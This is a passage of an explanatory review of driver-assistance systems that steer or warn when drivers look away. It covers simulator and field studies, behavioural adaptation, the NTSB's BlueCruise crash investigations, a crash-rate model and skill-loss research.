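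The case is stronger for lane warnings. When a simulated gust of wind pushed the car sideways, many attentive drivers corrected so quickly that they never noticed the gust, but it was a real threat to distracted drivers. *Matters of State* (Gaspar and Brown, 2020) tested the warnings in a high-fidelity simulator at the University of Iowa. Distracted drivers who got lane departure warnings responded faster and strayed less far than those who got none. There was no evidence that the warnings helped attentive drivers.

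A driver watching the road can see the car drifting and correct it with almost no thought. For a driver looking at a screen, a warning may be the first clear sign that anything is wrong. But even a driver looking straight at a braking car can take a moment to realise how fast the gap is closing.

That moment is longer for a driver who is thinking about something else. In two of the 15 rear-end crashes in the 100-car study, the driver seemed to be daydreaming or lost in thought. A camera that tracks the head would probably have classed both drivers as attentive. This is why SAVE-IT delayed its collision warning for forward-facing drivers instead of silencing it. It silenced the lane warning for these drivers, which would be dangerous for someone falling asleep with their head up.

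### Warning about the distraction itself

SAVE-IT also tried warning drivers whenever they looked away too much, whether or not there was danger. These alerts reduced glances away from the road, but drivers responded no faster when the car ahead braked, and in some cases slightly slower. Smith and colleagues worried that a visual alert about distraction gave drivers another thing to look at. A report shown after the drive worked better. By their fourth drive, people who had seen such reports braked sooner than people who hadn't, even though they looked away from the road about as much.

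A later test of a device already on sale had a similarly modest result. In *Do driver monitoring technologies improve the driving behaviour of distracted drivers?*, Bassani, Catani and colleagues (2023) had three groups of 14 people drive a simulated Italian motorway. One group just drove. The second also did arithmetic on a tablet to the right of the steering wheel. The third did the same while a camera device beeped when they looked down and, after three seconds, told them to look ahead. The researchers instructed this group to continue the arithmetic despite the warnings.

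Undistracted drivers wandered within their lane by about 22 cm (the standard deviation of their position). Doing arithmetic raised this to between 34 and 42 cm, depending on traffic, and with the device drivers wandered by 32 to 33 cm. This is described in the abstract as a considerable improvement, but in the statistical model the device's effect was under 6 cm and not significant (p = 0.125). Drivers with the device still wandered significantly more than undistracted ones.

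The device may also have had drawbacks. Distracted men with the device drove about 22 km/h faster than distracted men without it, perhaps because they felt safer, though each group had only nine men. In reaction tests, the device group responded more slowly to both sights and sounds after the drive than before it, while the distracted group without the device was significantly slower only in responding to sounds. Bassani and colleagues compared each group with its own earlier scores, so these results do not establish that the device made the slowing worse.

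The participants had orders to ignore the warning, and a driver who put the phone down at the first beep would presumably do better. But the experiment is a fair test of the drivers who cause the most worry, who hear the beep and finish the message anyway. A warning can do little for these drivers, but a system that steers might do more.

### Steering for a driver who is looking away

The main road evidence that help limited to distracted moments makes driving safer comes from field experiments by Blaschke and colleagues, which linked steering support to the use of the car's own screens. Every version of the support improved lane-keeping, and the stronger versions were the most useful. But most drivers stayed in their lane without it, which limits what the experiments can show about safety.

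*Using naturalistic and driving simulator data to model driver responses* (Svärd, Markkula and colleagues, 2023) examined 52 unintended lane departures, 40 on real roads in Sweden and the US and 12 in a simulator. Visually distracted drivers often began steering back before they looked up, apparently because they had noticed the drift in their peripheral vision.

A driver whose eyes are off the road can therefore still correct the car's path, and a system that steers during every long glance away will often duplicate a correction the driver was about to make. However, the sample leans towards drivers who coped. Of the 40 departures on real roads, 34 were shallow and the drivers resolved them without trouble, and three people accounted for about 90% of those 34. The other six were crashes or near-crashes.

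Cabrall and colleagues tested the stronger remedy in their 2018 simulator experiment. Each of the 31 participants drove the same empty road three times for just under six minutes, changing a CD six times. They drove once with no help, once with the backup, and once with the reverse arrangement, which forced them to take over when they looked away.

| Measure | Manual | Backup | Forced manual |
|---|---|---|---|
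| Share of time the machine steered | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| The same, only while the human steered | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| Score on the CD task (out of 10) | 8.50 | 9.00 | 8.67 |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

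All rows except the first and last show medians. The largest distance from the centre is the best guide to safety, because a single large deviation can take a car off the road. On that measure, the backup did clearly better than both alternatives. The difference between manual and forced manual driving was not significant by the study's strict standard.

In this experiment, the timing of the machine's help mattered more than the amount. The machine steered more than three times as much in the forced arrangement as in the other automated one, and kept the car closer to the centre on average, but the worst excursions were nearly twice as large. It did the easy steering and withdrew when the driver was least able to take over.

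The improvement while the human was steering needs more cautious interpretation. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that the machine left the car well centred before handing back control, or that drivers felt more confident with a backup. A simpler explanation is that the backup changed when the human was steering. In the manual drive, the human steered during the CD changes, when the car wandered most. With the backup, the machine steered through much of that time, so people were mostly looking at the road when they steered. Drivers would therefore seem to have improved even if their own steering had stayed the same.

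Even with the backup, more than half of the drivers drifted over 1.5 metres off centre at some point, far enough for a 2-metre-wide car to cross the line of the 5-metre lane. One reason is that help came late, because some drivers glanced back and forth between the CD player and the screen, which kept restarting the 1.5-second timer. It took about ten seconds from the start of each task before the machine was steering for 90% of the drivers.

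The conditions also favoured the machine. It steered perfectly, it controlled the speed in all three drives, and the road had no traffic or obstacles. Drivers got a score for the CD task and no penalty for leaving the lane. They looked away more when they had the backup, which did no harm on an empty road. Because the machine never failed, the experiment could not show what would happen when it made a mistake.

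### When the backup fails to see the obstacle

The Delft group's next experiment did include mistakes by the automation. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) put 91 students in a desktop simulator for less than three minutes each. A laptop beside them ran a number-memory task. A fallen tree blocked the road after about a minute, and a stalled motorcycle blocked it after about two. At 70 km/h, drivers had roughly five seconds to respond to the tree and two seconds for the motorcycle. The researchers programmed the automation to drive straight through both, as if its sensors had missed them.

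Two groups supervised automation that drove the whole way, one with a hand on the wheel and one without. A third group drove an ordinary simulated car. The other four groups drove with a backup. When it took over, it steered to the lane centre and gradually slowed the car. For two of these groups, the backup took over whenever the driver looked away ("eyes-only"). For the other two, it took over only if the car was also heading off the road or towards a collision ("context"). In each pair, one group had a display showing when the backup was active. The other had no display, and the researchers led its members to believe they were driving an ordinary car.

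The backup did well on several measures. Under supervised automation, people didn't respond to the hazard in 16 of 52 cases (12 with hands off the wheel, four with a hand on it). With a backup, drivers failed to notice the hazard or didn't try to respond in only three of 102 cases. They also looked away from the road 54% of the time, much less than the 75% under supervised automation and about the same as in the ordinary car.

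Adding context made the system far less intrusive, cutting its share of the driving from 56% to 17%. Drivers liked the change; among those who could see the display, satisfaction was 6.3 out of 10 with context and 3.9 without it. Hiding the display made no significant difference to any measure. People looked away 53% of the time with the display and 55% without it, so there was no sign that seeing the backup at work encouraged distraction. But the drives lasted under three minutes, which gives people little time to learn to rely on a system, so this is weak evidence that the display is harmless or unnecessary.

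The collision counts are much less favourable. The paper lists them by group, and adding them up gives the following totals.

| Group | Hit the tree | Hit the motorcycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 24 |
| Eyes-only backup | 10 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 12 of 52 (23%) |
| Context backup | 20 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 33 of 50 (66%) |

Drivers with a backup had 45 collisions in 102 encounters, while drivers in ordinary cars without one had none in 24. The researchers excluded one person from the ordinary-car group for having too much difficulty with the simulator, but including a single bad driver could not have eliminated so large a difference.

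The count of three failures in 102 is compatible with 45 collisions because it leaves out drivers who tried to avoid the hazard but hit it anyway. In 19 of the collisions, the experimenter saw the driver try to avoid the hazard but fail to regain control from the automation. Cabrall and colleagues attribute another 18 to faults in the system, which sometimes left a distracted driver in control and sometimes kept control from an attentive one. In five, nobody recorded whether the driver was aware of the hazard. The remaining three collisions are the three failures in the favourable count.

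The eye-tracking software also had an error. The researchers meant the backup to count a driver as distracted after 1.5 seconds of looking away and as attentive again after 2 seconds of looking at the road. But they forgot to adjust the software when they halved the eye tracker's frame rate, which doubled these times to 3 and 4 seconds. They argue that the correct settings would have made the advantages of context and of a hidden display easier to detect.

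For the collisions, the 4-second wait matters most. Drivers had about two seconds to respond to the motorcycle. A driver who looked up as it appeared, with the automation already on, could spend all of that time watching the car approach it, unable to steer. The eye-tracking records are consistent with this. In 33 of the 45 collisions the driver was looking at the driving scene at impact, and in 30 the automation was on. The intended wait of 2 seconds would have helped with the tree but hardly at all with the motorcycle.

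The paper does not explain why the context groups fared so much worse than the eyes-only groups. Speed is one likely reason. The eyes-only backup was on more than half the time and kept slowing the car, so those drivers averaged about 47 km/h, against 60 km/h with context, and had more time to react. The trigger may be another reason. If the system's forward radar registered the obstacle as a collision threat, it would have switched on the automation just before the impact, and the automation was programmed to ignore the obstacle.

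Some of the slower drivers may also never have reached the motorcycle. A car at a steady 70 km/h covers about 2,330 metres in two minutes, but the average eyes-only driver had covered only 1,937 metres when measurement stopped, nearly half a minute after the two-minute mark. The tree is a more reliable comparison, and the context groups still crashed there about twice as often, in 80% of cases against 38%.

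Cabrall and colleagues conclude that adding context reduced needless takeovers without making driving less safe. They base this on how safe drivers thought they had been and on the time the car spent off the road, which did not differ significantly between the groups. The collisions are evidence against this conclusion. Satisfaction was also evidently a poor guide to safety, since the group that rated its backup 6.3 out of 10 had hit an obstacle in 17 of 24 encounters, compared with six of 26 for the group that rated its backup 3.9.

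The evidence that the backup reduced time off the road is also weaker than the paper claims. Time off the road averaged 4% with the backup and 7% in ordinary driving. The paper calls this difference significant, but its statistical table gives a p-value of 0.068, which misses the paper's own threshold of 0.05.

Real cars with a backup wouldn't necessarily hit 44% of obstacles. In the experiment, the machine missed every hazard by design, the simulated car's handling felt slippery, and much of the system was malfunctioning. For such reasons, Cabrall and colleagues ask readers to ignore the absolute numbers and look only at differences between the groups. That is reasonable, but one of the largest differences in the study is that the backup groups did worse than the group with the ordinary car. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people who drive with a backup stay more involved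 than people who supervise automation, but that their involvement is of little use if they can't steer.

The argument for partnership was that the driver and the machine can correct each other's mistakes, which requires that both can act. Suppose a distracted driver would hit 10% of obstacles unaided, and the machine misses 1%. If the driver can always override the machine, and their errors are independent, together they hit 0.1%. If the machine shuts the driver out, they hit 1%, which is still better than the driver alone. But if the machine misses more obstacles than the driver would have hit, shutting the driver out is more dangerous than having no machine. In the Delft simulator, the machine missed every obstacle, although the unaided drivers hit none.

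## Do drivers pay less attention when they expect to be helped?

The Delft experiments were too short for people to change their habits, but drivers might change them over months of driving. A driver who looks at a phone normally runs a higher risk and has to correct the drift afterwards. Distraction-triggered assistance reduces both the risk and the correction needed, but only while the driver looks away, so it doesn't make watching the road any less work. If drivers respond by looking away more, the system will cause some of the distraction it is meant to compensate for.

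Paying less attention because help is expected would be a form of behavioural adaptation, a change in driving that follows the introduction of a system and that its designers did not intend. Drivers may also follow the car ahead more closely because they expect an earlier warning, or react more slowly when the expected help fails to come. Slower reactions of this kind are a sign of over-reliance and can do harm even if drivers are distracted no more than before.

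### What keeps a glance short?

Suppose a driver on a quiet road reads messages in one-second glances, then buys a car that steers during longer lapses in attention. The glances may get longer, depending on what kept them short before. Reinmüller describes three theories of driver behaviour that lead to different predictions.

Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis (1982) holds that each driver has a target level of risk and acts to stay near it. If the assistance makes a one-second glance feel less risky than the target, the driver will look away for longer, or drive faster, until the perceived risk returns to the target. Crash rates would then stay about the same. Because the theory concerns perceived risk, assistance that nobody noticed would keep its full benefit, and assistance that drivers overrated could increase crashes.

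Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala argued in 1974 that drivers aim to feel no risk and change their behavior only when something frightens them. On this zero-risk theory, drivers keep their glances away from the road short because longer ones have ended in a scare, such as looking up to find the car on the lane marking. Assistance that quietly keeps the car in its lane removes these scares, and the theory includes no target level of risk that would stop the glances from getting longer. A sharp push or a loud warning might keep glances short because it is unpleasant.

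In Ray Fuller's model, drivers try to keep the difficulty of driving steady by balancing the demands of the task against their own capability. Assistance that acts during a lapse in attention lowers those demands, which leaves the driver with capability to spare. This suggests that drivers would use their phones more on an empty motorway, where steering is most of the job, but would change their behaviour little in dense traffic, where they still have plenty to do.

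Of the three theories, only risk homeostasis implies that adaptation will cancel the whole benefit. Reinmüller objects that none of the three deals specifically with driver assistance or gives designers a basis for preventing the problem. Later researchers expect the likelihood of adaptation to depend mainly on how noticeable a safety measure is and how much protection drivers think it gives. In two surveys that Reinmüller cites, drivers said that electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, had led them to take more risks.

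The AAA Foundation's *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2016) puts more emphasis on misunderstanding. Harm can arise when a driver's understanding of the system is incomplete or wrong, for example if they believe that it brakes for stationary cars when it only steers. Better information would help that driver, but not one who understands the system and has decided to rely on the extra safety while reading or sending messages.

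### When a warning is weaker than expected

Reinmüller, Köhler and Steinhauser (2018), in *Adaptive warning signals adjusted to driver-passenger conversation*, tested what happens when an adaptive system misjudges the driver. In their study, 46 people drove on a test track and pressed a button whenever they got a signal, either a sound alone or a sound with a vibration. Sometimes they were also talking to a passenger.

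In one arrangement, drivers usually got the stronger signal during conversation and the plain sound at other times, as in a real adaptive system. The other arrangement reversed this. In both, one signal in five broke the pattern, to imitate a faulty driver monitor. Only one of the two groups of drivers knew about the patterns.

The reversed arrangement makes it possible to isolate the effect of expectation. A talking driver who hears only the plain sound gets the same help under both arrangements, but hearing only that sound is a failure under the adaptive arrangement and normal under the reversed one. If the driver reacts more slowly under the adaptive arrangement, the cause is what they expected.

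The vibration reduced the delay that conversation caused. But when drivers who knew the pattern expected the stronger signal and got only the sound, they reacted more slowly than the conversation and the weaker signal could explain. Drivers who did not know the pattern apparently never worked it out, and they showed no such extra delay.

Pressing a button, as drivers did in the study, is much simpler than avoiding a crash, and the signals came far more often than real collision warnings do. Drivers were protected by not knowing when the system would help, but that may not last on the road. Reinmüller thinks that people could learn the pattern through long use, or if the system's behaviour changed noticeably with the driver's state. A driver whose steering wheel moves by itself during every long look at a phone would hardly need to be told that the system responds to distraction.

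In the next experiment, from *Adaptive forward collision warnings*, Reinmueller and Steinhauser (2019) had 48 people drive a moving simulator behind a car that sometimes braked hard, with and without a visual task to distract them. (Reinmüller publishes under both spellings.) A standard system always gave a visual warning. The adaptive system gave the same warning, but for distracted drivers it also jerked the brakes or vibrated the steering wheel. All the drivers knew how it worked. In 20% of the braking events, the adaptive system treated a distracted driver as attentive or the reverse.

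When the adaptive system failed to trigger its stronger warning and gave distracted drivers only the visual one, they braked later and had more near-crashes than distracted drivers who got the same visual warning from the standard system. They were therefore worse off than if the car had never offered stronger help. Part of the harm came from the missing jerk or vibration, and part from drivers counting on it.

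Four in five of the adaptive system's warnings were correct, and these fully made up for the loss of safety that distraction caused. Yet even when Reinmüller and Steinhauser counted only the correct warnings, the adaptive system did no better overall than the standard one. This was because attentive drivers tended to respond less safely with the adaptive system, although it gave them an identical visual warning. Reinmüller suspects that they did so because the system was unreliable.

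More than 85% of the drivers preferred the adaptive system, mostly because it supported them when they were distracted. It had not made them safer overall, though, and neither had the system that people liked in the Delft simulator.

Reinmueller and Steinhauser also expected drivers to rely more on the brake jerk than on the vibration, because only the brake jerk slows the car. They found no difference, but drivers rated the two as about equally safe, so the experiment was a poor test of whether stronger help leads to more reliance. That question is important for a system that steers.

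Research on ordinary warnings also suggests that a warning system that fails can be worse than none. In two studies that Reinmüller reviews, drivers whose warning system failed to sound reacted more slowly than drivers without one. In another, frequent missed alarms made drivers rely on the system less, and they drove more slowly. Drivers may therefore be least prepared for a failure when the system rarely fails.

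### Following more closely

In both of those experiments, the researchers decided when drivers would be distracted, so neither could show whether people choose to be distracted more when they expect help. Reinmueller, Kiesel and Steinhauser (2020) measured this directly in *Adverse Behavioral Adaptation to Adaptive Forward Collision Warning Systems*. Forty-eight people drove a simulator with two collision warning systems while working on a task on the car's screen. One system's warnings had fixed timing. The other system warned drivers earlier when software tracking their eyes and screen use classified them as distracted.

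During the main part of the experiment, the car ahead never braked suddenly, so drivers almost never got a warning and knew about the systems only from the instructions. Any difference in results between the two systems therefore came from what drivers expected. This is realistic, since most people rarely hear a collision warning.

With the adaptive system, drivers left significantly shorter gaps to the car ahead. The system had no similar effect on the screen task. Reinmueller and colleagues conclude that drivers adapted only in the part of driving the system supported, namely speed and distance. This is evidence that people do take more risk when they expect to be safer, but here they did so by following more closely rather than by becoming more distracted.

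If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the driver behind must react within the time gap between them to avoid a crash. Following 0.3 seconds closer therefore cancels the benefit of reacting 0.3 seconds sooner. The earlier warning also helps only when the system detects distraction, whereas a driver who makes a habit of following closely has less time to react on every drive.

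At the end, the car ahead did brake unexpectedly. Distracted drivers reacted faster with the adaptive warning, but the situation was not generally less critical. Drivers who braked later seem to have compensated by braking harder.

Half of the experiment tested a display that showed some drivers whether the system judged them to be distracted. Those drivers spent more time on the screen task, completed more of it and looked away from the road more. Reinmüller suggests that seeing the system at work encouraged them to use the safety margin they expected from it. Alternatively, the display may have shown them how long they could look away before the system judged them distracted, which encouraged them to use that time. Either way, designers who show drivers what the monitor detects risk encouraging them to look away more.

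Other warnings have had similar effects. Naujoks and Totzke (2014), in *Behavioral adaptation caused by predictive warning systems*, studied alerts about the tail of a traffic jam ahead. Drivers changed their speed, following distance and involvement in other tasks, by amounts that depended on their age and the traffic. Reinmüller counts this among the cases in which drivers engaged more in other tasks.

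### Steering help that secretly stopped

A field experiment on steering had a different result. In *Negative Behavioral Adaptation to Lane-Keeping Assistance Systems*, Breyer, Blaschke and colleagues (2010) let drivers get used to a system that helped them stay in their lane, then repeatedly switched it off without telling them. If the drivers had been relying on the system to steer, their cars should have drifted while it was off.

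Breyer and colleagues found no negative adaptation to the system. Even after long use, drivers controlled the car's position well enough, and neither their driving nor their own accounts showed excessive trust.

This is the most encouraging result for backup automation, because the experiment took place on real roads and tested help with steering. One plausible explanation is that drivers can feel steering support through the wheel and so notice when it stops. A collision warning is silent nearly all the time, so drivers get no such cue when it stops working. The system in this experiment also left the driver steering throughout. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich, where Breyer worked, notes that lane-keeping systems require one hand on the wheel to stop people from doing something else all the time.

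The experiment tested whether drivers still steered properly, not whether they looked at their phones more. The help also did not depend on whether drivers were distracted. A driver who gets steering help only when looking away has a reason to look away that these drivers did not have.

### What drivers do with automation on real roads

Most evidence from everyday driving concerns supervised automation. The AAA Foundation studied people whose cars could control speed and steering together. In one data set, using both systems at once was associated with 50% higher odds of doing another task, and 80% higher odds of doing one that needed the eyes or hands.

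When the odds of a driver doing something else rise by some percentage, the time spent on it rises by a smaller percentage. If a driver does something else for half of the journey, the odds are 1 to 1. Raising them by 50% gives 1.5 to 1, or 60% of the journey. If a driver spends 10% of the time on tasks that need the eyes or hands, raising the odds by 80% brings that to about 17%. The second change is more worrying because these tasks take attention off the road, and the driver spends two-thirds more time on them.

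Several field studies suggest that drivers pay less attention when partial automation is on. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites two by Ian Reagan, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and others, which found that drivers handled phones and in-car devices more with the automation on than when driving manually. Two more, by Gaspar and Carney and by Morando and others, found that drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time, both on average and in their longest glances.

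It is hard to establish in such studies that automation makes drivers less attentive, because people tend to switch it on when the road is easy, and they might pick up a phone on an easy road anyway. Comparing the same drivers with and without automation controls for differences between people, but not for differences between roads.

Insurance claims come closer to measuring the net effect of driver assistance, because they count the crashes that still happen after drivers have adapted to it. Gershon, Zuby and colleagues (2023), in *How Technology Can Help Reduce Driver Distraction*, report an analysis of Subaru's DriverFocus, a camera that sounds an alert when the driver seems inattentive or drowsy. Cars with this option had significantly fewer claims for collisions and for damage to other people's property than the same models without it. Injury claims were also lower, but not significantly.

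Gershon and colleagues caution that nobody has yet linked the reductions to distracted or drowsy driving. People who pay extra for such a camera may also have been more careful drivers already. DriverFocus warns drivers who look away, whereas a backup helps them, so fewer claims with DriverFocus would not show that drivers respond well to a backup.

### The BlueCruise crashes

Two fatal crashes in 2024 show how drivers can stop supervising the system. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain US highways and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. A camera checks their gaze, and the car warns them if they look away for five seconds without a break. Looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds resets the timer.

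In San Antonio, a driver following navigation directions to a charging station hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The Ford was doing about 75 mph (120 km/h), and neither driver nor car braked. NTSB investigators recovered the driver's glances for the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
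| Screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s, then impact |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, and the monitor classified him as attentive throughout. It had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. His eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash, and the Honda had been in clear view for about 12 seconds.

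A detector using the two-in-six rule from the Iowa comparison would have flagged this driver at least 2.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB recommends that Ford detect short distractions that add up over a longer period.

The driver's short looks at the road probably felt like enough, but they were not. Laboratory studies that the NTSB cites suggest that people are more likely to miss a hazard in a brief look when hazards are rare. In one study, half of the driving scenes contained a hazard, and people could detect it in less than half a second. People in another study, where only 1% of scenes contained one, missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards after a brief look. Stopped cars are rarer still on a quiet motorway, so a driver who checks the road for 0.4 seconds does not expect to see one.

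A long glance away from the road can slow drivers' reactions even after they look back. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, hazards appeared only after drivers had looked back at the road. Drivers took 1.5 seconds to respond after glances away of less than 1.1 seconds, and none crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds to respond, and some crashed.

The San Antonio driver had bought his car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and, by the NTSB's account, understood the system. The NTSB nevertheless attributes the crash to distraction that stemmed from over-reliance. His over-reliance seems more likely to have come from growing used to a system that worked than from misunderstanding what it could do.

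The automation was also weak where the driver needed it. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for vehicles its sensors have not detected moving, a choice Ford made to avoid braking for bridges and signs. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect automatic emergency braking to recognise a stationary car in these conditions either. The argument for partnership assumes that the driver and the machine fail independently, but here months of reliable steering had helped to cause the driver's lapse, which coincided with a known limitation of the machine.

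In the Philadelphia crash a week later, the car hit two stationary vehicles at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing both of their drivers. The NTSB estimates that the Ford's driver had roughly twice the legal limit of alcohol in her blood, so the crash is much weaker evidence about ordinary over-reliance. The monitor recorded her as looking through the windscreen, but an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had someone else hold a phone there and look at it, the monitor again recorded the driver as watching the road. The NTSB thinks she probably held it there to avoid alerts, which would be another form of adaptation to the system.

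Nobody yet knows how common such crashes are. Ford reported 35 crashes involving its supervised automation to the US government between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by autumn 2026. Calculating crashes per mile from these figures would be misleading, because they cover different periods, the crash reports include driving with hands on the wheel, and the NTSB believes that carmakers never learn of some crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum.

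### Why this carries over only partly to backup automation

The NTSB distinguishes between drivers whose minds wander because they have too little to do and drivers who deliberately misuse the automation, for instance to text. Backup automation should reduce mind-wandering, since the driver is steering most of the time. It may not reduce deliberate misuse, because a driver who wants to read a message will find it easier if the car steers in the meantime.

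Supervised automation also gives the same help whether or not the driver watches the road. Studies of it therefore cannot show how drivers behave when they get help only if they look away, and could underestimate how tempted they would be to do so.

Tying help to distraction changes drivers' reasons for deceiving the monitor. A driver using BlueCruise can avoid alerts by hiding a phone from the camera, but a driver who does this with a backup system loses its help. Drivers who find the interventions annoying may still hide the phone and give up that protection. A timer that resets after a fifth of a second would be just as harmful in a backup system, which would treat a driver like the one in San Antonio as attentive and leave him to steer.

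How often the system acts probably matters too. Flannagan and others at the University of Michigan compared a system that constantly centred the car with one that stepped in only near the edge of the lane. Over five drives, people seemed to think the centring system was more capable, perhaps because it steered more often and more obviously. Drivers might put little trust in a backup that steers a few times a month, but they might trust one that steers during every long glance away from the road nearly as much as supervised automation.

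There is little direct evidence, and it is mixed. In the Delft simulator, drivers with backup assistance looked away from the road more than unassisted drivers did in 2018, but not in 2020.

### How much extra distraction would cancel the benefit?

Suppose a driver is distracted for a share *d* of the time and is *k* times as likely to crash while distracted as while attentive. If the crash rate while attentive is 1, the overall rate is

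(1 − d) + k × d

Now suppose that a backup prevents a share *e* of crashes during distraction, and that the driver responds by being distracted for a larger share of the time, *D*. The rate becomes

(1 − D) + k × (1 − e) × D

The two are equal, and the benefit is gone, when

D / d = (k − 1) / (k × (1 − e) − 1)

Reinmüller cites a study of everyday driving in which people were doing something distracting more than half the time, and their crash risk was about twice as high when they were. *k* = 2 is therefore a reasonable value for distraction in general. The 100-car study found much higher risks for some tasks, such as reaching for a moving object, so the table also uses *k* = 10.

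| Crashes during distraction that the backup prevents | Increase in distraction that cancels the benefit, if distraction doubles the risk | The same, if distraction multiplies the risk by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 13% |
| 20% | 67% | 29% |
| 30% | 150% | 50% |
| 50% | No increase would | 125% |

In the 50% row, a distraction that doubles the risk becomes no more dangerous than attentive driving, so the driver can look away all the time without losing the benefit. With riskier tasks, the driver can look away much less before the benefit is lost.

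In the AAA Foundation's figures, supervised automation seemed to raise by 80% the odds that drivers were doing tasks that need the eyes or hands. If a backup had the same effect, a driver who spent 10% of the time on such tasks would then spend about 17%. By this rough estimate, if distraction makes a crash 10 times as likely (*k* = 10), the backup would have to prevent at least 36% of crashes during distraction to keep the total from rising. Nobody has measured what share a real backup would prevent.

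Drivers could also lose the benefit by choosing more dangerous distractions, even if they are distracted no longer than before. Suppose a backup prevents 20% of crashes during distraction, and a driver is distracted half the time, at twice the crash risk of attentive driving. If the driver switches from changing the radio to reading messages, and the average distracted moment would, without the backup, be 2.5 times as dangerous as attentive driving, the overall crash rate returns to what it was before the backup was added.

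Closer following would have a similar effect. For the same driver, the backup lowers the overall rate from 1.5 to 1.3. If the driver also follows more closely, as people did in the experiment by Reinmueller and colleagues, and this raises the crash risk by 15% at all times, the rate returns to about 1.5.

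## Do drivers lose skill when a system covers their lapses?

Drivers who look away more because they expect help could stop doing so in a car without the system. Losing the ability to drive well unaided would be harder to reverse. The loss would matter in any borrowed or older car without the system, and whenever the system failed to act, for instance because sunglasses hid the driver's eyes from the camera.

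Skill loss is a decline in driving performance that remains after drivers have had time to readjust to driving unaided. People often mistakenly use the term for other effects. Drivers may react slowly while a system is on because they are paying less attention. When it switches off, they may show an after-effect, steering badly for some seconds or minutes because they are still allowing for help they no longer get.

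*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in which people covered about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those using the automation rated their own awareness higher, yet they travelled further before reacting both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign. The experiment is part of a larger project on skill decay, but it measured only slow reactions while the automation was on, because six kilometres is too short for anyone to lose a skill.

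The answer also depends on the skill. Drivers practise steering for nearly every second they drive. Hazard perception, or spotting trouble early, depends more on where they look and what they expect. Drivers also learn when they can look away and for how long, and distraction-triggered assistance affects that habit most directly.

### Why constant correction can weaken learning

The main theoretical reason to expect skill loss is the guidance hypothesis, which comes from research on how people learn movements. It holds that extra feedback improves performance while people have it but leaves them performing worse once it stops, because they rely on it instead of learning to use the information that the task itself provides. For a driver, that information is mostly the view of the road.

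*Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, by de Winter and Dodou, describes a classic test in its critique of constant steering guidance. People learned to move a lever to a target they could not see. For one group, a block stopped the lever at the target in 83% of practice attempts. The other group had the block in 50% of attempts at first, then 33%, then 16%. Everyone was accurate when the block was there. Without it, the group that had practised with the block more often did worse, and the gap was especially large after a night's sleep and when the target moved.

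After-effects have a different cause. In another experiment that de Winter and Dodou describe, a robotic device pushed people's hands sideways as they reached for a target, and they learned to push back. When the force unexpectedly stopped, their hands veered in the opposite direction because they were still correcting for it, not because they had lost the ability to reach.

If constant correction is the problem, one remedy is to correct people only when they stray outside a tolerance band. De Winter had helped to test a version of this on 60 people without a driving licence, in four groups of 15. They practised keeping a simulated car in its lane for three eight-minute sessions. The seat vibrated for one group when the car was more than half a metre from the lane centre, and for another when it was within half a metre. The other two groups got no feedback about their position. All four groups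 then drove two more sessions without the lane-position feedback, one straight away and one a day later.

Vibration outside the band worked better than vibration inside it, both late in practice and after the feedback stopped. De Winter and Dodou use this result to argue that cars should help only as needed. But the advantage over the groups without position feedback shrank once the vibration ended, so the experiment does not show that learners gained much lasting skill. The vibration also only signalled errors, which learners had to correct themselves, whereas a backup makes the correction for the driver.

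De Winter and Dodou cite an experiment closer to this kind of assistance, in which people learning to steer a simulated vehicle learned more from guidance given only as needed than from fixed guidance. Constant information can also make learners pay too much attention to trivial errors. For this point, they cite *Effects of Concurrent Continuous Visual Feedback on Learning the Lane Keeping Task*, by van Leeuwen, de Groot and colleagues, in which 30 student drivers trained in a simulator.

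All of this concerns people who are still learning, and some of it concerns very simple movements. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that extra feedback may help people learn complex skills and may keep beginners from being overwhelmed. An experienced driver has already learned to steer, so the hypothesis gives more reason to worry about novices than about someone with 20 years of unaided driving.

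### When steering help switches off

Cabrall and colleagues based part of their case for backup automation on an earlier Delft simulator experiment with 32 licensed drivers. Each drove the same road five times at 100 km/h, taking just over seven minutes each time, while responding to red squares that appeared on the screen. One drive had no steering help. Two had help only when the system predicted that the car would be more than half a metre from the lane centre, and in one of these the help continued until the car was almost back in the centre. The other two had constant guidance, one at normal strength and one at double.

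Near the end of each drive, the help stopped without warning 41 metres before a bend. The table compares the car's largest distance from the lane centre in that bend with its largest distance in an identical bend earlier in the drive, averaged across drivers.

| Steering help | Earlier bend, help available | Bend after the help stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Outside the band only | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
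| Outside the band, then back to the centre | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
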